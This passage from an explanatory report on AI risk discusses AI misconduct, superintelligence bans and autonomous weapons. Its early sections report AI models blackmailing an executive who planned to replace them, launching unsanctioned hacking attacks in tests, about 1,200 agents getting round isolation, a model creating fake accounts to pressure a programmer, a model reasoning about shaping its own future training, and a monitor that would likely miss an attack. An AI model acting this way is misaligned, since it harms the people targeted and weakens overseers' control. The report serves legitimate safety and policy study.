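| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models improved greatly after Mythos 5. OpenAI's models got worse, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported in September. GPT-5.5 had a clean record, but it usually gave up for practical reasons, and a more skilful model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead.

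Opus 5.5 did not attack in 300 runs, but even an accurate count of zero only rules out high rates. If those runs were independent, its real rate could still be as high as about 1% (with no attacks, the usual upper limit at 95% confidence is 3 divided by the number of runs). A model that millions of people use could misbehave often even at a much lower rate.

The models' suspicions about the test also complicate the comparison. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it might act differently towards real targets. Anthropic's newer models often recognised the runs as alignment tests, whereas Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models' improvement could come from better training or from being better at spotting tests, and AISI cannot tell which.

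### Are the scenarios contrived?

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a controlled study from June 2025, gave 16 models from several companies the job of handling email at a fictional firm. In one scenario, emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Direct instructions against such conduct reduced it but did not eliminate it. The study is open to the common objection that researchers get alarming behaviour by writing alarming scenarios.

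The researchers designed the scenario to leave the models few other ways to protect their goals, and a real employee's inbox is unlikely to contain such a convenient secret. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it wrote that the situation was real (55%) than when it wrote that it was being tested (6.5%). This counts against the idea that the model was only playing along with a story, although what it wrote is weak evidence of what it believed.

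Nobody designed the July incidents to provoke misconduct, but their circumstances were unusual too. OpenAI had told its agents to hack and had given some of them impossible tasks. In the British test, nobody had told the models to avoid the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and disabled safeguards. The Record reported that AISI urged caution and accepted that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour.

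Four other incidents occurred after a testing partner told Claude models they had no internet access and then connected them by mistake. Anthropic searched for similar cases by having Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Attack rates from tests like these are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary users will encounter this behavior. But the unusual conditions don't excuse it. Companies hire human security testers with the same skills and at least as much freedom, and expect them not to attack strangers when they get stuck.

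Most of the misconduct so far served a task that someone had assigned. Theorists worry more about a model that acts to protect its goals from later training. In October 2026, the safety research company Apollo Research reported a first hint of this in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would affect future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals, because a model that is wrong about what its developers want would resist correction just as firmly.

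### How far can one infer from these models to a superintelligence?

The most careful outside assessment of present risk is METR's October review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, a reason that will no longer hold once models become more capable. It gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

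The evidence strongly supports one step in Carlsmith's argument, that current training can produce models that look good enough to use but still take harmful actions nobody wanted. It supports some other steps less well. Mythos 5 failed AISI's test after Anthropic had already deployed it. The evidence also weakens the case for relying only on restricted access, the approach Narayanan and Kapoor favour. OpenAI had meant its agents to be fully isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way round the isolation.

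The evidence for the later steps is much weaker. None of these agents is known to have sought lasting power over people. Their aims were narrow, and activity on the message board fell sharply once many of the agents' runs had ended. A system that would break the law to get a passing score might, with far greater abilities, do something much worse for the same score, or it might pass honestly because no task was too hard for it. Evidence from present models can't establish which is more likely.

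The evidence also becomes harder to collect as models become more capable. Investigators understood both incidents largely because the models wrote down their reasoning in language people could follow. But according to Järviniemi and colleagues, in one of Anthropic's own incidents the software that checks transcripts for misconduct would probably have missed the attack, because the model's reasoning made it sound legitimate. A superintelligent system would presumably also be better at recognising tests than any current model.

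### What experts estimate

The largest survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The mean was about 16% because a minority gave much higher figures. Another group, asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. A specific route to disaster can't be more probable than disaster overall, so many of these answers were probably rough impressions. Only about 15% of the people invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to reply.

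Forecasters with good track records have given lower estimates. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports the results of a 2022 tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on ordinary political and economic questions, gave 0.38%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. Both groups badly underestimated the speed of AI progress. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%, but AI achieved it in July 2025. Their low extinction estimates partly reflected an expectation that powerful AI was far off, though underestimating progress doesn't show that they underestimated the danger as well.

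Individual estimates vary even more. In 2021, Carlsmith put the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. Yudkowsky and Soares think such a catastrophe is close to certain. No one can check these estimates against past cases, because there are none. They are useful mainly for showing how much informed people disagree, though few put the risk at zero.

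Forecasts of when such systems will arrive have moved much earlier. Respondents to Grace's 2023 survey gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The AI Futures Project now expects something similar much sooner. In its November 2026 update, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Earlier, even the author with the shortest timeline had given only even odds of this before 2029. The authors now put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The forecast rests mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so it could shift again if that estimate is wrong or the speed-up runs into bottlenecks.

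## What would a ban on superintelligence forbid, and could it be checked?

If the shortest forecasts are right, governments have at most a year or two to forbid superintelligence. Such a law is unusually hard to write because nobody has built a superintelligent system. Legislators can define one by its abilities or by the damage it could do, but officials couldn't safely test for either. Legislators can also regulate something measurable that comes earlier, such as how much computing a developer uses to train a model. That rule is much easier to enforce, but it will catch some harmless systems and may miss a dangerous one.

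### Four attempts at a definition

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, launched its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories want governments to prohibit its development until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and the project has "strong public buy-in". They include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Steve Bannon, who advised President Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised President Obama.

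The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or which country's public would have to agree. Stuart Russell, who signed it, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, but it is a moratorium because it sets conditions for lifting the prohibition. The institute commissioned a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported today's unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which overstates the result, because people can want regulation without wanting development to stop.

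The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a far more detailed text by the British campaign group ControlAI, defines superintelligence by its effects. The definition covers any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It does not mention human-level performance, so it might cover a narrow program that was extremely good at breaking into military networks but not a system that surpassed every human mathematician.

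A prosecutor could hardly prove that a system was able to overcome the British state without letting it try, so the draft also covers earlier steps. It lists four "precursor skills": breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the system can use it without meaningful human direction. Anyone whose work is designed to materially improve such a skill would be guilty of facilitating superintelligence. So would anyone who pursued automated AI research, in which an AI system shapes the research without a person's approval before each "material stage". Individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could be liable for £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would normally have to order the model destroyed.

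These offences cover work that falls well short of superintelligence. A security company that trained an agent to find weak points in its clients' networks without human help would be improving a precursor skill, and the draft does not accept good intentions as a defence. But a laboratory could let AI do most of the work of designing the next model if a person approved each stage in advance. The size of a "material stage" would therefore matter a great deal, but the draft does not define the term.

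The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in Parliament on 8 September 2026. The introduced version appears to follow the campaign's draft closely. The law firm Pinsent Masons' report, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, quotes an almost identical definition and describes the same controls on precursors, new criminal offences and duty on the government to seek a worldwide ban.

In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar released a one-page summary of their American bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some models already on sale arguably meet that definition. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill they introduced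 on 23 September is narrower. It covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, and any system that could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

The bill would also immediately pause work on "advanced" systems, those that take at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell them. A separate provision bans systems with "precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to deceive people, to modify the system's own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A literal reading of "deceive" would cover Claude Mythos 5, which created fake accounts to pressure a programmer.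 Offenders could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

The fourth text is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors would check how much computing a developer used for training rather than whether a system met this definition. If a developer exceeds the treaty's training limits without authorisation, the treaty presumes that the developer is trying to build superintelligence.

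| Text | What counts as superintelligence | Measurable or earlier stand-in | When the prohibition ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks | None | On scientific consensus and public support |
| ControlAI's draft bill | AI that could seriously harm UK security by overcoming the state | Four precursor skills; automated AI research | No end date |
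| Sanders–Casar bill | AI that beats humans in most domains, or could disempower humanity | 10²⁵ training operations; precursor characteristics | Never for superintelligence; the wider pause ends once the new department has staff and rules |
| MIRI's draft treaty | AI that could destroy humanity | 10²⁴ training operations | When alignment is solved and other risks are under control, perhaps after decades |

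### How the MIRI treaty would work

The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, on which each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections. In an emergency, it could change the numerical limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

The draft treaty's central rule forbids any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Some developers had already exceeded this limit when Scher and colleagues wrote the draft. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

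A developer planning a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to hand over its code and data for review and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and give written approval. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. People could keep using models that existed before the treaty, including the 50 to 100 that had already exceeded the limit by mid-2025, but could not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further. The technical body could authorise larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

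Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but their proposal limits how much computing goes into them because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

To enforce these limits, governments would need to know where the chips are. The treaty would require every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit applies to each cluster, so a company could keep several small ones as long as it didn't network them, combine them or move chips around to avoid monitoring. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters above the limit might have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely.

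Governments would also track new chips from the factory. This is made easier by the supply chain's dependence on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine essential to making them. China is building its own supply chain, which would make tracking harder.

Inspectors would then check what the chips in declared facilities were doing. Training a model requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished one does, at least with the methods of 2025. A facility with deliberately slow connections between its chips could therefore run finished models for customers but couldn't do large-scale training. Inspectors could also install cameras and power meters, and repeat some of the declared work to check that the results matched. If they still couldn't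 verify a facility's activity, its owner would have to switch the chips off.

The treaty also bans research towards more capable general AI, and research that would make violations harder to detect. Members would begin by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that did not join. If they caught anyone working towards superintelligence, they would use diplomacy and sanctions, and then "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. That wording could cover sabotage or military force.

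### How far could 16 chips get?

The limit of 16 chips makes sense only in combination with the limits on training. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format that developers commonly use for training. If it spends half its time on useful work, 16 of them perform

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

The time needed to reach each threshold is then

10²² ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) = 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks

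10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) = 125 million seconds, or about four years.

Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because they assume a less precise number format, in which the chip works twice as fast. On either assumption, someone with an undeclared but legal cluster could easily complete a run that should be monitored, but would need years of uninterrupted computing to complete a forbidden one.

A cheat could use more chips. About 250 H100s, costing roughly $8 million at the same price, would complete 10²⁴ operations in three months. Scher and colleagues think that governments could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A determined government or company could therefore probably break the 10²⁴ limit in secret. The treaty depends on superintelligence requiring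 so much more computation than this that anyone trying to build it would need a site too large to hide.

Better algorithms weaken this assumption. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, after *t* years a developer could match a run of 10²⁴ operations with 10²⁴/3ᵗ operations.

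| Years of further progress | Operations needed to match the original 10²⁴ run | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 4 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 16 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 5 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 8 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 18 days |

Shortly after the fourth year, the requirement would fall below 10²², the threshold under which developers need no permission. The technical body could keep lowering the limits, but it would have to look for ever smaller clusters and eventually for home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor people's own computers, and think it would be wrong to do so.

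This is why the treaty restricts research as well as chips. The safety margin would disappear within a few years if research were unrestricted, but could last much longer under a successful ban. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another invention like that could remove much of the margin before anyone could change the rules.

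Scher and colleagues based their limits on the algorithms of mid-2025. If algorithms have kept improving at the same rate since August 2025, a permitted training run of 10²⁴ operations today would achieve as much as a run of more than 4 × 10²⁴ would have then, which is about what DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. A treaty based on their reasoning would now need lower limits to keep the same margin.

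### Chips are easier to check than ideas

A better training method may be a few pages of code, which makes it harder to detect than a data centre. Scher and colleagues hope to detect forbidden research through interviews with researchers, rewards and protection for whistleblowers, and ordinary intelligence work. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, few enough for governments to keep track of. An unfamiliar technique in a monitored training run would also be evidence that someone had broken the ban.

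But this plan assumes that people do the research. A model good enough at AI research could look for better algorithms on approved chips in an approved building. An inspector who checked only that the chips weren't training a new model would find nothing wrong. The only person who could be interviewed or report the work might be whoever had started the model. ControlAI's draft makes automated research a crime, but inspectors would still need to examine what models were being asked to do, which is far more intrusive than measuring how fast chips exchange data.

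Scher and colleagues recognise a version of this problem and say that a ban has to come before anyone trains a system that can substantially automate AI research. Otherwise, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Even partial automation would undermine a ban on research. Limits on training also don't stop a developer from making an existing model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem.

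Tamper-resistant mechanisms built into chips could report how the chips were being used, so inspectors wouldn't have to be present all the time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that versions secure against a capable government would take two to five years to develop, although cruder ones might be ready within months. Neither kind would help with undeclared chips, and a government running a secret project could obstruct the search for them on its own territory. Scher and colleagues admit that consolidation alone might not give other countries enough assurance.

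Under a treaty, enormous training runs would therefore be much easier to detect than small ones or forbidden research. Detecting them would still be useful if superintelligence needs runs that large. Nobody knows whether it does, and further progress in algorithms makes that need less likely.

### Objections to a ban

Some critics think the definitions are too vague to justify prison sentences. To address this, ControlAI's draft would require the government to publish the precautions that developers must take, along with its evidence for them, and to review that evidence at least every six months. A developer who had taken prescribed precautions could report an accidental breach under a scheme meant to remove the fear of prosecution. This would help companies acting in good faith, but officials would still decide much of what the law forbade after it had passed. MIRI's numerical limits are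 clear from the start, but they may be set at the wrong level, and Scher and colleagues describe them as guesses.

A central objection in Washington is that China would carry on. Sanders compares the problem to nuclear arms control, on which Ronald Reagan reached agreement with Mikhail Gorbachev (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). That is a good argument for a treaty, but Sanders's bill would begin a pause in the United States without waiting for one. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, it could gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They thought an agreement between the two countries would gain perhaps a couple of years if it were not enforced in other countries.

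The treaty would encourage other countries to join by letting members buy chips and own large clusters under supervision, while sellers would normally have to refuse outsiders. This would have the most effect on countries that can't make advanced chips, and much less on China, whose participation matters most. China would have to accept American inspectors in its data centres, and President Trump would have to accept Chinese inspectors in American ones. He told the UN in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", which is hard to reconcile with an agreement that nobody should have it.

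A British ban on its own would achieve even less. Under ControlAI's draft, work is an offence only if a substantial part of it takes place in the United Kingdom. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would be affected but could move the relevant work abroad. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents a domestic law as a first step towards an international agreement, and would oblige ministers to convene an international meeting on the subject every six months.

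Supporters of a ban say that it would sacrifice few of AI's benefits. The Future of Life Institute wants companies to build controllable tools for particular problems in health, energy and education. Casar expects medical breakthroughs to continue because his bill wouldn't pause all AI. The MIRI treaty would leave existing models in use and make exceptions for specialised systems. But the distinction between a tool and a general system is less clear in practice than these proposals suggest, because companies build coding assistants and research software on the same general models that a limit on training would freeze. A freeze would therefore also slow improvements in many useful products. Scher and colleagues accept this slowdown. Whether it is justified depends mostly on the probability of catastrophe, on which experts disagree widely.

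A ban might also protect the companies that are already ahead. A firm that owned a model trained with 10²⁵ operations could keep selling it, while a new competitor couldn't legally train one with even a fifth as much computing. Supporters can reply that leading companies would also lose a lot, since investors value them partly for models they have yet to build, and that anyone could keep using existing models whose weights are public. A licensing system has a similar weakness, because a large company can afford years of paperwork more easily than a small one. Incumbents would probably do best under a rule that let them keep developing models and made entry expensive, so the concern applies at least as much to the American bill's charters, and to milder proposals, as to a complete halt.

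### Slowing down without a ban

None of the four texts is close to becoming law. Sobel introduced his bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a short slot to argue for a new law. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). The bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, was due on 13 November, but bills of this kind very rarely pass without government support, and the government had already refused to give it. On the day the bill was introduced, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were considering narrower measures against risks to national security.

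The Sanders–Casar bill has the support of several employees at AI companies, but Cappelletti reported that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach". No government is known to have adopted MIRI's draft. MIRI concedes that the political will doesn't exist and suggests beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures.

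Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes a general pause but has proposed the most detailed alternative to a ban from industry. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, proposes that American law require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading laboratories, and let the government block dangerous training. A company that had developed a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

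The waiting period applies to using AI to develop its own successors, which ControlAI would make a crime. Two or three months might be enough to find faults that testers already know how to look for, but it is far too short to establish the years of success in alignment that Scher and colleagues would want before lifting their ban. Amodei's plan therefore makes most sense if the danger is that companies are too hurried to use the safety methods they have. If adequate methods don't exist yet, a short delay wouldn't produce them, although the power to block training could still stop a particular project.

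Amodei had called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. The November plan is still a proposal, and the White House seems unlikely to adopt it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Anthropic would certainly find the rules easier to meet than a small competitor. But the power to block training would apply to Anthropic too, and might hurt it more than any other company if its model were the strongest.

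Governments could also prepare for a ban without committing to one. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarises a strategy from the research organisation RAND, which advises the United States to keep its options open because nobody knows how the next few years will go. Its recommendations include developing technology to verify possible agreements and finding out who controls large amounts of computing power. RAND aims partly to secure an American advantage, which MIRI's treaty would give up, but both plans need much of the same equipment. Starting to develop that equipment only after leaders had decided to sign would be of little use.

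The British government has also chosen measures short of a ban. On 30 November, in a speech published by the Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. The parliamentarians who wrote to Burnham in September had asked him to use the presidency to pursue an international agreement against superintelligence, but none of the compact's announced aims would forbid a company from building it. Burnham has indicated that agreement on international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

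## How could autonomous weapons start or widen a war?

Armed forces already use AI to find targets, and some of their weapons can attack without human approval. Researchers who study how such weapons could start a war distinguish accidental escalation from inadvertent escalation. Accidental escalation begins with something nobody meant to happen, such as a missile hitting the wrong aircraft. In inadvertent escalation, one side acts deliberately and the other takes the act as more hostile than it was. For example, a warship that starts jamming radar as a precaution may lead its rival to think an attack has begun.

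### How much do today's weapons decide?

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) describes a Human Rights Watch scale that classifies weapons by a person's role in the "loop" of finding and attacking a target. The table adds a category for weapons that a person steers throughout.

| Level | What the person does | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-operated | Finds the target and steers the weapon into it | Obeys the controls | A drone that a pilot flies by video |
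| Human in the loop | Chooses the target and orders the attack | Guides itself to that target | A drone that steers itself over the last stretch after the pilot has marked a vehicle |
| Human on the loop | Watches and can stop an attack | Selects and engages targets | A Patriot air-defence battery in automatic mode |
| Human out of the loop | Activates the weapon | Selects and engages targets unsupervised | Israel's Harpy, which circles over an area and dives onto radar transmitters |

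Only the last two levels are autonomous weapons. They include Patriot batteries, whose operators may step in but don't have to. Ukraine uses these batteries against Russian missiles, and both the Ukrainian and Russian armies fly drones at the first two levels. Fully autonomous attacks are much harder to document, because a drone's wreckage looks the same whether a pilot or software chose the target, and operators can often change the level of autonomy during a battle.

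Much of the AI in current wars doesn't fire weapons. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes several systems that help armies make decisions. Israel's Gospel and Lavender have recommended targets in Gaza, and Ukraine's Delta combines data from battlefield sensors. With the American Maven Smart System, twenty people matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders in minutes what used to take hours or days, which helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time.

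Accounts differ on how much people check such recommendations before acting on them. Early reports said that Israeli operators had only seconds to review a target that Lavender recommended. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of the system reflected how much uncertainty its commanders had decided to accept.

### Mistaken engagement

The simplest way for an autonomous weapon to start a war is by misreading a sensor signal. Its software could wrongly label another country's aircraft as hostile, and the weapon would shoot it down. That country can't tell that a program made a mistake, so it may treat the loss as an attack and retaliate. The country that owns the weapon is then under real attack and has its own reasons to respond.

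In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people, according to Horowitz and Kahn (2023) in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Human mistakes and an established practice of relying on the automatic settings also contributed. The dead were American and British airmen, so no one retaliated. If the aircraft had belonged to a rival during a crisis, that rival might have retaliated.

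Even a very low error rate adds up. Suppose that a battery tracks 1,000 objects a day and wrongly attacks one in every 100,000. It handles 30,000 tracks in 30 days, so

P(at least one false engagement) = 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

A person who catches some of the errors lowers the risk, and additional batteries raise it.

| Share of errors the person stops | One battery, 30 days | Ten batteries, 30 days |
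|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 95% |
| 90% | 3% | 26% |
| 30% | 19% | 88% |

The inputs are invented, and the calculation assumes that errors are independent, when real errors would probably cluster. Jamming or an unfamiliar type of aircraft could cause many errors within an hour, most likely during a crisis, when supervisors are busiest.

### Would the supervisor catch the error?

Whether a supervisor stops nearer 90% of errors or 30% depends largely on automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn measured it among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, that they believed came from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The estimated chance of switching after advice from an algorithm was 20% for people with the least background in AI,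 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared their answers with those of 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. The cadets switched to wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of all trials, and the survey respondents in 9.0%. Counting only the trials in which the algorithm was wrong, the adjusted estimates are about 8% for cadets and 18% for survey respondents. Both groups also failed to switch to correct advice in about 45% of trials, though some people may have been confident in their first answer.

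This is encouraging, and would put the cadets close to the 90% row of the table. But the task was easier than supervising a weapon in one important way, because participants made their own judgement before they saw the advice. A Patriot operator usually sees the machine's label first, and may have spent hours watching it be right. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying quality. People are therefore most likely to stop checking a weapon that errs only once in 100,000 tracks, so improving the machine's accuracy could make human supervision less effective.

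### Decisions faster than leaders can follow

Armies automate weapons partly to react faster. Once one side does, its rival has a strong reason to follow, because the slower side may lose its weapons before it can use them. If both sides automate, their leaders may learn of a clash only after the weapons have exchanged fire several times. Stopping then means accepting losses without retaliating, which is politically much harder than not starting.

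The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) warns that if combat becomes too fast for humans to control, leaders could lose control of escalation and find the war harder to end. It says Chinese scholars call this point a battlefield "singularity", while some Americans call it "hyperwar". In November 2026, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put hostilities beyond human control (*No weapon, technology or method of war*, 2026).

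A wargame gives some support to the worry about speed. RAND researchers ran it for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), simulating a conflict that involved both AI and autonomous systems, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had, which an opponent might easily miss or misread. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals of de-escalation. The game was exploratory, so it shows that people who know the subject can escalate by accident in this way, but not how often they would.

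### Two automated forces reacting to each other

Speed becomes more dangerous when both sides' systems respond to each other. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, discusses the fear of "flash wars", a name that recalls the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour as trading programs reacted to one another. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but no authority has similar power over the software of two hostile armies.

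Suppose each side's system answers any hostile move with one that is 20% more forceful. The tenth reply is then about six times as forceful as the first move (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2), even though neither system has malfunctioned. Leaders would have ten hours to telephone each other during this exchange if officers took an hour to approve each reply, but less than two minutes if software replied every ten seconds.

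If each reply is instead 20% weaker than the move before it, the tenth reply has only about a tenth of the original force (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11), and faster systems calm the crisis sooner. The danger comes from combining speed with rules that overreact. An army could test its own rules for overreaction, but it can't test them against its enemy's, which are secret. No war is known to have begun this way, so the case for taking the risk seriously rests on the stock-market analogy and on games like RAND's.

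### Weapons in the hands of armed groups

Target-recognition software costs almost nothing to copy, and small drones are cheap. An armed group that combined them could attack without using a radio link that its victim could trace. A government that can't identify the attacker may blame a hostile neighbour, especially if the two are already in a crisis. The nuclear scholar James Johnson has asked how such groups might use AI to put pressure on nuclear-armed states.

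Armed groups can already provoke conflict between states without AI. In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and launched strikes on it two weeks later. Autonomous drones would make such attacks harder to attribute, and possibly more frequent. But a group that wants to provoke a war may prefer methods it knows will work, so it's hard to judge how much autonomy would add to the danger.

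### Links to nuclear command

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These pledges would rule out a machine that launched missiles by itself, but they wouldn't prevent software from sorting the warnings, estimating the enemy's intentions or drafting the options that a president sees. RAND (2020) pointed out that an AI system could advise on escalation without any connection to the launchers.

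Such advice could lead a president to retaliate for an attack that never happened. Sensors might report a possible attack, and software might rate it as probably real. The president would have only minutes to decide, too few for anyone to check the rating. The government would still have kept its pledge, because a human made the decision. Johnson argues that such tools are fundamentally destabilising because they replace human empathy, intuition and critical thinking.

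A weapon can also act autonomously after a human orders its launch. RAND describes Status-6, a Russian underwater drone that would carry a nuclear weapon to the American coast at perhaps 100 kilometres an hour and evade defences on its own. It needs this autonomy because communicating underwater is difficult, which could also make it hard to recall if Russia and the United States agreed to stop.

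### Language models in simulated crises

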